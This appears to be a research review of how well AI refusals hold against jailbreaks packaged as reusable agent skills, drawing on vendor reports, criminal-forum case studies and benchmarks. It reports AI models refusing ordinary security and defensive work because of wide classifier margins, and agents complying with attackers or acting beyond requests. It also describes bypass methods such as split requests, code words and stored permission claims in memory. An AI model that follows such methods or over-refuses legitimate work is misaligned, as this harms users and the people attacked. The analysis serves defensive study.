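# How long AI refusals hold against reusable jailbreak modules in agent frameworks

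## Refusals, jailbreaks and agent modules

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. Commercial chatbots normally refuse to write ransomware, for example. A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or procedure that makes such protection fail. Jailbreaks used to circulate mainly as text that people copied and pasted into a chat window. Some people now package them as components that an AI agent can load and reuse, and update them much as programmers update software. AI developers keep changing their models and filters to stop the bypasses they learn about.

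### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model first learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Most of its refusing comes from a later stage, post-training. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with model answers and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the model gives those answers a high probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, states the quantity that training minimises. For a single example it comes to

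$$\text{loss}(w) = -\sum_{i} \log p_w(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here q is the prompt, a_i is the i-th token of the target answer, and p_w is the probability that a model with weights w gives that token after everything before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over the data set, which mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal. The formula has no separate term for danger, so the model learns to imitate refusals the same way it learns to imitate any other answer. According to the paper, which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, it is often enough for refusal pairs to make up about 5% of the data for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. That figure is for toxic prompts in general, so it is weak evidence about prompts built to get past the training.

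Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that refusal statements in the training answers push models towards superficial cues. A model may then refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because it resembles "How do I shoot someone?". Training only on the rationales, without the refusal statements, reduced these false refusals and kept safety comparable. The finding concerns harmless requests that look harmful. An inference from it is that the same reliance on superficial cues probably also makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request that looks like something else.

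The training method also affects how a model computes refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Training on reasoning produced a distinct way of computing refusal in all three models. No method combined refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, undiminished general capability, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small edits. These models are small, and the results may differ for flagship models.

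### The layers around the model

Trained refusals sometimes fail, so developers add other safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written shortly before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, lists three layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline threat detection and disruption. Anthropic lists similar safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model and adds access controls.

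A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks those it scores as dangerous. It can block an answer even when the main model would have given it in full. In Anthropic's two-stage design, a lightweight probe checks the main model's internal activations on every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. An earlier version, which evaluated them separately, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's own tests. That version increased compute by 23.7%, compared with about 1% for the newer design.

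Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This mostly affects people doing ordinary programming and security work.

Monitoring is slower. It checks past use for patterns of misuse so that the developer can act on them, sometimes after the model has given a harmful answer. Finally, the model's behaviour also depends on account rules. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and at launch it reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. The same prompt to the same model on the same day can therefore succeed from one account and fail from another.

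A refusal rate may therefore describe only one layer of a system's defenses. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists that gain under its work on the model itself, so the remaining 8.5% is probably not the share that would get through the whole system.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered weights

According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Familiar kinds include framing the request as role-play, hiding its intent behind codes or translation, and approaching the goal in small steps over several exchanges.

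Jailbreaks differ in breadth. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a test of flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains of misuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which the bypass obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, who may be a person or another model. The automated judge in that study agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless outcomes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The study's success rates are therefore more likely too low than too high.

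People often confuse jailbreaking, in which the user is normally the attacker, with prompt injection, in which the user can be the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line of text in a CV that instructs the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction because it has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the CV. Both are just text from which it predicts the next token.

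*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate steps of an attack. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the text that the model reads, and jailbreaking then gets past the model's refusal to act on them. An attack may need both steps, or only injection if the planted instruction asks for something the model would do for anyone, such as forwarding a message. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also separates the two, reporting improved resistance to each. The vocabulary is not settled, because security writers also speak of "direct" prompt injection when the user types the manipulative text, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Below, prompt injection means hidden instructions in content that an agent reads.

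Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its weights or retrain it until it no longer refuses, after which no jailbreak is needed. As Timm and colleagues point out, the maker of a hosted model can add defences beyond the model's own training, and usually does. The maker of an open-weight model cannot add such defences to a copy on somebody else's computer, or repair that copy. Asking how long a bypass survives repair therefore makes most sense for hosted models.

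### Agents and the modules they load

An agent framework is software that lets a model plan, use tools, keep memory and act over many steps. The framework gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a search. The framework carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A jailbreak that would produce an objectionable paragraph in a chat window can, in an agent framework, trigger actions in any system the agent can access.

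Agents also load modules, usually called skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a text file of instructions and, if needed, scripts and other documents. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) notes that several agent tools support it.

An agent uses a module in stages. If the module formats reports, for example, the agent sees only its name and a short description at startup, which might say that it puts quarterly reports into house style. Only when a user asks for a quarterly report does the agent read the full instructions, such as the order of headings, how to round figures and where the tables go. If the report needs a chart, the agent opens another file from the module's folder or runs a chart-drawing script without reading it. *Inside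 the Skill Market* (2026) calls these stages discovery, interpretation, execution and completion.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) counts something as a skill only if people can write, version, test and update it without changing the model's weights or the framework's code, and the agent loads it on demand. This excludes standing instructions that apply to every session, single tools such as web search, and the agent's control loop.

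*SKILLLITE* (2026) describes public registries where third parties publish skills for others to install, and points out that these extend an agent's software supply chain beyond the original developers. The usual worry is that a malicious skill will steal data from the person who installs it, and Anthropic advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source. A bypass module, by contrast, is a jailbreak packaged as a component that an agent framework can load and reuse. Its user installs it on purpose to get around the model developer's protections, so advice to install only from trusted sources does nothing to stop it. The module can inherit features of the skill format that are also useful for honest work, such as version numbers, easy updates and some portability between tools, and its user need not understand how it works.

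### Three levels at which a bypass can survive

Suppose a service filters messages one at a time, and someone discovers that a forbidden question gets through if its parts arrive separately and the model puts them together. This bypass exists at three levels:

- The wording is the exact set of messages that worked.
- The technique is the method of splitting a request and having the model reassemble it.
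- The weakness is the flaw that the method uses, namely that the filter never judges the whole to which the parts add up.

A patch is any change a developer makes to the model, a classifier or an access rule to stop a known bypass. Suppose a module splits a harmful request across several messages. If the developer teaches the filter to recognise those exact messages, that wording stops working, but a rewritten set may pass the next day. If the developer trains the filter on many kinds of split request, splitting may stop working altogether. But another technique could use the same flaw, which is that the filter checks each part separately. For example, it could define a code word in the question and use it in the answer, so that neither half looks dangerous alone. Only a filter that reads the whole exchange fixes this flaw.

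The example is simplified, but Anthropic found both kinds of attack effective against its first classifiers. It attributed part of the problem to checking inputs and outputs separately. To address this, it used a classifier that reads whole exchanges, which cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half, though some still succeeded.

Most claims about how long jailbreaks last are easier to understand if one separates individual jailbreaks from the vulnerability they exploit. Brodt and colleagues write that any particular jailbreak loses force as vendors update models and filters, while the underlying vulnerability persists. Timm and colleagues similarly assumed that providers patch widely circulated texts, so they mostly took the mechanisms from public sources and wrote new versions. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini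 3.1 Pro, but none were against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Publicly known techniques therefore still worked against some companies' models in July 2026 and failed in this form against others. The static test replayed fixed attacks. An adaptive test, which changes the attack in response to the target, might have found more.

### "It was patched" and "it still works"

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier and now says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique. In the same announcement, Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

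A developer who counts blocked requests and a user who shows off one success can both be reporting honestly on the same technique and the same system. A block rate of 99% lets through one attempt in a hundred. If attempts were independent, someone who made a hundred of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and monitoring might well flag a hundred of them in a row. The developer and the user may also be talking about different accounts or model versions, or about wordings that only look alike.

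How much a jailbreak helps an attacker matters just as much. According to Anthropic, the few requests that get past the new classifier may yield information too limited to be useful to an attacker. The company also found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, so the bypass gave an attacker little beyond what existing tools already offered. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, though researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong.

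A test at launch cannot show how well refusals will hold later. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), expects new methods of evasion to appear during a model's deployment and more people to try them. Evaluators therefore have to track durability, meaning how well refusals keep their measured strength over time, across patches and model versions. They also have to track how long each bypass keeps working. A jailbreak prompt that nobody maintains may stop working once its wording is blocked, but a module can have a maintainer who replaces the wording after each patch and switches to another technique when the old one fails. How long do refusals hold against a bypass that is packaged and maintained this way, and how long does the bypass keep working after a patch?

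## How packaging lowers the barrier to offensive use

Anyone who wants to misuse a model with a standalone jailbreak prompt has to find one that still works, adapt it to the model, re-enter it in each new session, and look for a replacement after a patch. A bypass module can do most of this work. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether the module's users can then break into systems.

### What a module adds to a loose prompt

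The simplest thing packaging adds is storage. Someone with only a prompt also has to know the steps around it. A skill's folder can include scripts for those steps, which the agent can run with its own privileges, as *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) points out. If the folder contains a complete bypass, the user doesn't have to collect the pieces or understand how they fit together.

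Public jailbreak prompts have also become harder to find, which makes a stored bypass more valuable. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that members of criminal forums told people looking for a Claude jailbreak that easy public prompts were no longer available, and that developing new ones was expensive because providers eventually close the accounts involved. Check Point also found a packaged jailbreak for a coding agent circulating on forums, with screenshots that supposedly showed it producing remote-access malware. The company reports no test of its own, so this is much stronger evidence that people distribute such packages than that the packages work.

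A module can also save its user from having to choose a jailbreak. With unpackaged prompts, the user has to anticipate a refusal, remember which prompt suits the request, and insert it at the right moment. An agent selects the appropriate skill itself, so the user only has to state a goal. If the module contains several techniques and rules for choosing between them, the user doesn't even need to know that the techniques differ.

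Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a commercial phishing service whose sellers picked a model for each task and built the jailbreak into the platform, so customers never choose a model or see the jailbreak. A buyer with no knowledge of AI can use the service to search stolen mailboxes and draft fraudulent payment requests. EvilTokens is a good example of packaging, but it provides little evidence about the refusals of flagship models because it runs its riskiest steps on open-weight models and uses an OpenAI model only for translation.

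Packaging can also make a bypass persist across sessions. Pasted text normally works only in the session in which someone pastes it, whereas a bypass stored where the agent reads it at the start of every session keeps working. Check Point Research describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one operator sent 1,088 prompts across 34 sessions between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and the AI executed 5,317 commands. The model refused at first. The operator then stored guidance in the project's standing context, which carried over to later sessions, so the operator did not have to repeat the bypass. According to Check Point Research, the agent's later actions were consistent with the stored material and included steps that the operator had not asked for.

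A skill can have the same lasting effect as this kind of standing context, which is not strictly a skill itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, includes one that changes the agent so that every later session fetches and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never invokes the skill again.

Finally, the user can leave maintenance to someone else. When a patch stops a standalone prompt from working, each user has to notice, work out what changed, and find or write a replacement. The maintainer of a module can do this once and publish a new version for everyone. There is little evidence that maintainers do this. After the security company Sekoia exposed EvilTokens, the service stayed online and its operators announced more AI features, but Check Point does not document them repairing a bypass after a patch. Relying on a maintainer is also risky, because a module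 that can download an improved bypass can also download malware. People who install one may be giving its author control of their machines.

Such modules are already in circulation. On 19 April 2026, an audit by the security company Snyk gave a critical risk rating to a publicly listed skill meant to bypass models' safety controls. The skill is for an open-source agent framework. The audit covers the skill's contents but does not measure how often the bypass works or how many people have installed it.

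We also can't use scans to determine how common bypass modules are. In *MalSkillBench*, about 93% of the skills that Snyk's scanner flagged were malicious, but it missed about 71% of the malicious ones. A flag from this scanner is therefore fairly good evidence that a skill is malicious, but a count of its flags would probably be far too low. Other scanners may overcount. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the share of skills reported as suspicious ranges from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on another, and high shares may reflect many false alarms. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that people who upload malicious skills often republish them under new names, so removing a listing does not necessarily remove the module.

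### One seller's path from tutorial to product

In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026), of the network-security company Cato Networks, describes a Russian-speaking newcomer to a cybercrime forum who first explained bypasses and then packaged them. In March 2026 the newcomer posted a free tutorial on getting past Claude Opus's refusals. On 21 June he advertised a finished product that scans websites for vulnerabilities and writes a report on them.

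The date of the tutorial is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's report on Cato's research gives 31 March, while Cato's own page gives 13 March. The product followed either 82 or 100 days later, and Maor's phrase "nearly three months later" fits 31 March better.

The product combines Claude Opus 4.8 and a second language model with fourteen conventional scanning tools. Such tools work without a language model, so some of the product's capabilities do not depend on a bypass.

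The seller said he had paid only $4 on the grey market for a Claude API key, a code that lets software use the model at the account holder's expense. Maor gives no price for the product itself. The seller said he gave the tutorial away because he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust. In June he offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners who could help him make money from the tool. Maor calls the platform "commercially deployed" but documents no sales.

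Several of the most striking details come only from the seller. He claimed that:

- his income depended on his methods;
- one of them works in 90% of cases;
- the product can assess a website in under ten minutes;
- its instructions derive from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5, meaning the hidden text that a developer places before the user's messages.

Maor reports no test of these claims, although he treats the leak as fact in his conclusions. Another forum member said the methods worked, but an endorsement from a stranger on a criminal forum is weak evidence.

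Sellers in this market have exaggerated before. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI. It ran instead on several commercial and third-party products, including Google's Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts behind it. Check Point notes that earlier "dark" language-model services largely failed to deliver what they promised. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a range of AI attack tools on criminal markets, but Sophos says it has not validated their claimed capabilities. The Xanthorox case also shows that when a packaged service depends on a hosted model, the model's provider can cut it off by closing accounts, even if the bypass itself still works.

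Cato has a commercial reason to make the case sound alarming, since it sells network security and promotes its services on the same page. Maor presents the story as a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is beginning to follow, which is more than one case can support. The case does show that one person could go from a tutorial to an advertised product in about three months without training or stealing a model.

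### Prompt logs from criminals' machines

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a 4 August 2026 study by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, has the advantage of relying on what attackers typed rather than what they advertised. Talos collected prompt histories, configuration files and tools from machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed this material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

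Talos calls the collection "significant" but does not state its size, the number of operators, or the share of requests that models refused, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from it. The collection also over-represents careless operators because of how Talos obtained the logs. It excludes people who secure their servers, and perhaps also those who gave up after the first refusal and left little behind.

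Refusals gave little protection in the cases Cisco Talos examined. Most of the time the operator claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate evasion, though some operators split their work into parts that looked harmless. One fraud operator stored a claim of permission in the model's memory so that it applied to every later session, which Talos considers more durable than persuading the model each time. Talos says the weakness was not specific to any one model or platform.

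The individual cases are less uniform than that summary. In one, a model refused to test a company's systems until the user supplied written authorisation or a link to a bug bounty programme, under which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In another, the model declined to run an exploit against a live website and to build a page for harvesting credentials, yet the same user got it to attack other systems after briefly claiming to own them. Refusals in these logs seem inconsistent rather than absent. Some also came late. One model began to resist a man building tools to flood servers with traffic only after giving him the basic version.

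Talos also found that the operator's skill largely determined how much the model could help. The table lists four of Talos's cases, with its assessment of each operator's skill.

| Operation | Operator's skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to flood servers with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Basic tools, after which every repair meant persuading the model again |
| Bulk e-mail platform | Intermediate to advanced with e-mail, novice to intermediate as a developer | A large platform with persistent faults, many of which the AI had introduced itself |
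| Harvesting credentials from web servers | Intermediate as an operator, novice to intermediate as a developer | Data from 54 targets, using an exploit adapted from public research |
| Testing Brazilian websites, perhaps partly without permission | Junior to intermediate in security | About 1.9 million password attempts without a successful login |

More capable operators got much further with a toolkit called Hephaestus, which ran whole intrusions unattended using more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks. They compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused. It expects private packages like Hephaestus to spread, partly because AI agents can improve them by analysing logs of past attacks.

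One weakness of the finding about skill is that Talos judged the operators' skill from the same logs that contained their results. An analyst who sees clumsy output will tend to rate the operator as a novice, and that alone would produce some of the link between skill and results. A better test would measure skill beforehand.

Cisco sells security products, and Talos uses the study to advise companies to explore AI agents for their own security work. The finding that refusals fail everywhere supports that advice. It is a little easier to believe that unskilled criminals get substandard results, because that finding does less to help Cisco's sales.

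### Getting past a model and getting into a system

The phrase "lower barrier" runs together two different skills. One is getting the model to comply. The other is using its help against a real target, which includes choosing the target, recognising when the output is wrong, and knowing what to try after the first failure. A rough way to relate them is

$$s = b \times a$$

The chance that a user gets past the refusals is b, the chance that the attack succeeds once the model complies is a, and the chance of both is s. A bypass module raises b and leaves a unchanged. Because b cannot exceed 1, the module can multiply s by at most 1/b, where b is the value without the module.

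A bypass module helps its user more when refusals work well against everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice gets past the refusals half the time and 4% of the attacks then succeed, for an overall chance of 2%. A module that always gets past the refusals doubles that to 4%. If stronger safeguards cut the novice's own rate of getting through to 5%, the overall chance without a module falls to 0.2%, and the same module multiplies it by twenty. The example treats getting past refusals and carrying out an attack as separate skills, but in practice they overlap, because someone who knows how security testers work can also write more believable requests.

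The closest thing to an experiment on the second skill comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off, while the others had only the internet. The group given models had no classifiers to bypass, but it showed no significant improvement on the trial's primary measure and a modest benefit at intermediate steps, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies.

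In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested tasks done entirely on a computer and found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. Cyberattacks also happen on computers, so this study may be the better guide to them. However, answering a set of questions is easier than breaking into a defended system. Both studies also used models from 2025.

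Direct evidence from security is sparse. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an agent framework on "capture the flag" exercises, in which players look for deliberately planted flaws. The framework lowered the entry barrier mainly by giving the learner structure and a sense of what to do next. This result is only suggestive, because the study had one participant and the problems were designed to have solutions.

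Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a much stronger claim than Talos in one of its headings, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a lone French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys and took about 140,000 records from a platform that political campaigns use, and an espionage group with two undergraduates among its operators.

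These people were not obviously novices, though. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, with Claude's help, and built custom tools. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical. The two reports may be compatible if models raise everyone's ability but leave much of the gap between novices and experts. Google took a similar position in February 2026, saying that underground AI tools can help people with limited technical ability attack more often and more effectively, but that financially motivated criminals had not yet made breakthroughs in developing such tools.

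Modules that contain attack knowledge can also raise the second factor in the formula. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a skill plugin, built from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, that steers a model towards analysing code as an experienced researcher would. Google saw attackers experimenting with it. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group ran much of its work through skills, and that the human operator intervened mainly to refine them. A novice with both an attack module and a bypass module would face a much lower barrier than one with the bypass alone. But the people in the espionage case were professionals, and neither company documents a novice succeeding this way.

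### When simple requests or unrestricted models are enough

A bypass module adds little if a model already complies when a user simply claims to have permission. At least one large operation apparently used no bypass. Check Point describes Bissa Scanner, a mass-exploitation platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises, whose operator used Claude through its standard interface to troubleshoot and refine the software. Researchers documented no jailbreak, and the individual requests may have looked like ordinary programming.

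An attacker can also change models. In one of Talos's cases, a commercial model refused to look for flaws in an app, and the operator moved to an "uncensored" model that did the work quickly. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a module to jailbreak the first model.

But unrestricted models have had drawbacks. In early 2026, Check Point Research found forum members estimating that a useful self-hosted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train. One vendor of attack tools had concluded that local models were more of a burden than a help. The seller in the Cato case gave a much lower figure, $3 an hour, for renting a server to run an unrestricted open-weight model. The higher estimates probably include training that the renter would skip, and the hourly price doesn't measure the quality of the output.

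Check Point also cites a comparison from the RAPTOR project, an open-source security research framework. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at about $0.03 per vulnerability, while code from locally hosted models was "often broken". These figures are from the start of the year, and Talos's case from the summer suggests that unrestricted models have since become good enough for at least some attacks.

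The value of a bypass module depends heavily on which model an attacker needs. It is low if an older hosted model accepts simple requests or an unrestricted model can do the job. It is higher if the attacker needs one of the most capable hosted models and its safeguards stop simple requests. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the harm they can do. However, the models were available for only part of that period, and the finding covers only activity that Anthropic detected. The random combinations that Timm and colleagues tried produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5, and finding one takes extensive expert work. Packaging a jailbreak for a model like this would let people use it who could never have found it themselves.

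Sharing also has a drawback for attackers. A provider that obtains a popular module can study it and train its classifiers on it, which it cannot do with a bypass that one person keeps private. After disrupting the misuse it reported in February, Google used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

A module also cannot supply an account, and providers close accounts they catch being misused. Criminals weaken this obstacle by selling access separately. Sophos found sellers offering API keys through shared accounts and brokers. When a key is stolen, according to Anthropic, its legitimate owner pays for the computing and appears responsible for the activity. An attacker can now get access from one supplier and a bypass from another, and may be able to get attack tools for free.

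### Reusable attacks in defensive testing

Defenders also want reusable attacks. A tester who packages a set of attacks can run it unchanged against every new version of a model, and another team can repeat the test. When testers type prompts by hand, a different result may come from how the tester wrote the prompts rather than from the model.

Automation also lets testers examine far more cases. *CONTRA* (2026) uses a language model to search for agent configurations in which a skill leads to harmful actions, and found at least one for 75.1% of 473 real skills. A single such configuration is enough for a skill to count, so this does not mean that three quarters of skills harm ordinary users. Tools that only inspect a skill's files missed some of this behaviour.

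Established security researchers built RAPTOR, a legitimate set of offensive modules, from skill files that turn a general coding agent into one that finds and exploits flaws. They published it openly, and Check Point found people discussing it on criminal forums. Talos describes an apparently legitimate bug bounty researcher who gave an agent written rules about which systems it could test. The agent helped produce more than 40 catalogued findings without refusing, so the researcher got the benefits of a reusable setup without needing a bypass.

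Other defenders do run into refusals. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, its responders tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so the team used an open-weight model on its own infrastructure. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this kind of obstacle a "safety penalty" for defenders. Such refusals do hinder defenders, but that is at least as strong a reason to give verified defenders access to less restricted models as it is to distribute bypasses to everyone.

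A file alone is often not enough to tell who will use it and why. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), which scanned 134,934 skills, separates tools for security research and red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) from skills that attack their own users. It leaves open whether the research and red-team tools count as malicious, because that depends on context. Talos had the same difficulty with people, since someone who claims to be working for a client may be telling the truth or may be saying so to persuade the model.

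Testing and attacking still require different designs. A tester needs to know whether the refusal failed but doesn't need the answer an attacker wants. A test tool can therefore record the outcome and withhold the harmful content, and it can run only on systems whose owners have agreed. Testers can take repeated measurements without a module that leaves someone's everyday agent unrestricted in every later session. They can also control when their results come out. *CONTRA*, for example, plans full publication only after disclosing its findings to the maintainers of ClawHub, a public hub for skills.

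## Whether refusals measured in chat hold inside agents

Most published refusal rates come from chat tests. A tester sends a harmful request, the model answers, and a judge decides whether it refused. An agent given the same request makes a series of decisions and might refuse at any of them or at none. A 2024 study found that models acting as browser agents often carried out requests they had refused in chat. Tests of newer models mostly don't make this comparison, so it is less clear how large the gap is now.

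### Where an agent can refuse

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a fake charity for flood victims and collect donations. The model's first input contains this request, along with the framework's instructions, a list of tools, the names and descriptions of installed modules, and whatever the agent has kept in memory. The harmful purpose is explicit, so this is the easiest point to refuse.

Memory can make a harmful request look routine, for example when the user leaves out the word "fake" and the memory contains a note that he runs a registered charity. The model usually can't tell whether somebody checked that claim or the user typed it last week to avoid a refusal, as one fraud operator in Talos's logs did. Evaluators who start every test with an empty memory will miss this.

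The model then makes a plan, perhaps a donation page, a written appeal, a payment account and a mailing. It has a second chance to refuse here, because it can still see all the parts together. Once the agent starts calling tools, each step looks more innocent, since thousands of honest charities also need appeals for flood victims. Some frameworks also give each part of the plan to a separate agent, and the one that writes the appeal may never see the original request. If that agent doesn't refuse, its refusal training has hardly failed, because nothing it read was harmful.

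The result of a tool call can make a task's harmful purpose apparent again. For example, the agent might look up the charity's registration number and find that no such charity exists. A model that stops at this point has refused, but the donation page may already be online. Evaluators therefore need to record whether the agent refused, when it refused, and what it had already done. Long runs can make late refusals less likely, because many frameworks summarise earlier steps to save space, and a summary can omit the detail that showed the task was harmful.

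The main lesson for defenders is to keep the original goal attached to every later action and to judge the run as a whole. A monitor that scores each tool call separately can miss harm spread across several calls, just as a filter that reads split messages one at a time can miss the full request.

Agents load skills on demand, so the model may refuse before a bypass module's text has entered its context. Once the agent has loaded the module, that text can influence every later step. An evaluation that tests the model only before or only after loading could give quite a misleading refusal rate.

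### The tests of 2024

In 2024, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published *AgentHarm*, a benchmark from the AI safety startup Gray Swan and AISI. It has 110 harmful tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The tools are simulated, so if an agent sends a threatening e-mail, nobody receives it. The benchmark records refusals and gives each run a harm score, with partial credit for the steps that the agent completes correctly.

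Comparing the refusal rate with the harm score helps separate a model's willingness to do a task from its ability to finish it. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%, so almost all of the missing 18 points must come from mistakes rather than refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without a jailbreak, refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. A single jailbreak template, adapted for agents and reused across tasks, cut its refusals to 16.7% and raised its harm score to 68.7%. The template also cut GPT-4o's refusals from 48.9% to 13.6% and raised its harm score from 48.4% to 72.7%.

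The high harm scores after the jailbreak matter because a bypass can also make a model worse at its task. A model that stops refusing but loses track of the task is much less useful to an attacker. In *AgentHarm*, the jailbroken models still carried out coherent multi-step tasks. The template was also reusable, which makes it a fairly close precursor to a bypass module, although it had no maintainer and could not choose between techniques.

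Kumar, Lau, Vijayakumar and colleagues compared chat and agents more directly in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, also from 2024. They wrote or collected 100 harmful behaviours that a model could carry out through a web browser, and tested them on synthetic and real websites. Models that refused a request as chatbots often went ahead with it as browser agents. Jailbreaks designed for chat also worked well on the agents. When people rewrote the requests, the agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours and the o1-preview agent attempted 63.

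The study measured whether agents attempted harmful tasks, and an agent that tries to do something harmful in a browser may still fail by clicking the wrong button. Such failures limit harm in the short run, but they are a poor reason to call a model safe, because the next version may make fewer mistakes and do much more harm with the same refusal rate. Evaluators who publish only a combined score for willingness and ability can't show whether an agent did little harm because it refused or because it failed.

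The gap may have arisen because developers had trained refusals mostly on chat, so a request surrounded by tool descriptions and web pages was unlike the training examples. All the models in both studies are old, and developers have had two years to fix this. *AgentHarm* has been public since 2024, so its tasks may have entered training data. A current model that scores well on it could have learned to refuse those particular tasks.

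### The same attack in a different context

An agent's context changes constantly, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how much this matters by keeping the harmful request and the jailbreak fixed and changing only the system prompt. They call the condition that earlier context puts the model in its "operational state", and write the attack success rate as a function of three things:

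$$\text{ASR}(m, a, s)$$

Here m is the model, a is the attack and s is the state. Most jailbreak tests vary m and a but leave s at its default, with no special system prompt.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters against three kinds of attack. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Another uses the target's next-token probabilities, and the third runs an evolutionary search with full access to the target. The researchers prepared each attack against the model in its default state, then replayed the text unchanged under five system prompts, each giving the model a personality based on one of the Big Five traits. GPT-4 judged the results. The researchers had the models always choose the most probable token, so that random sampling would not explain the differences.

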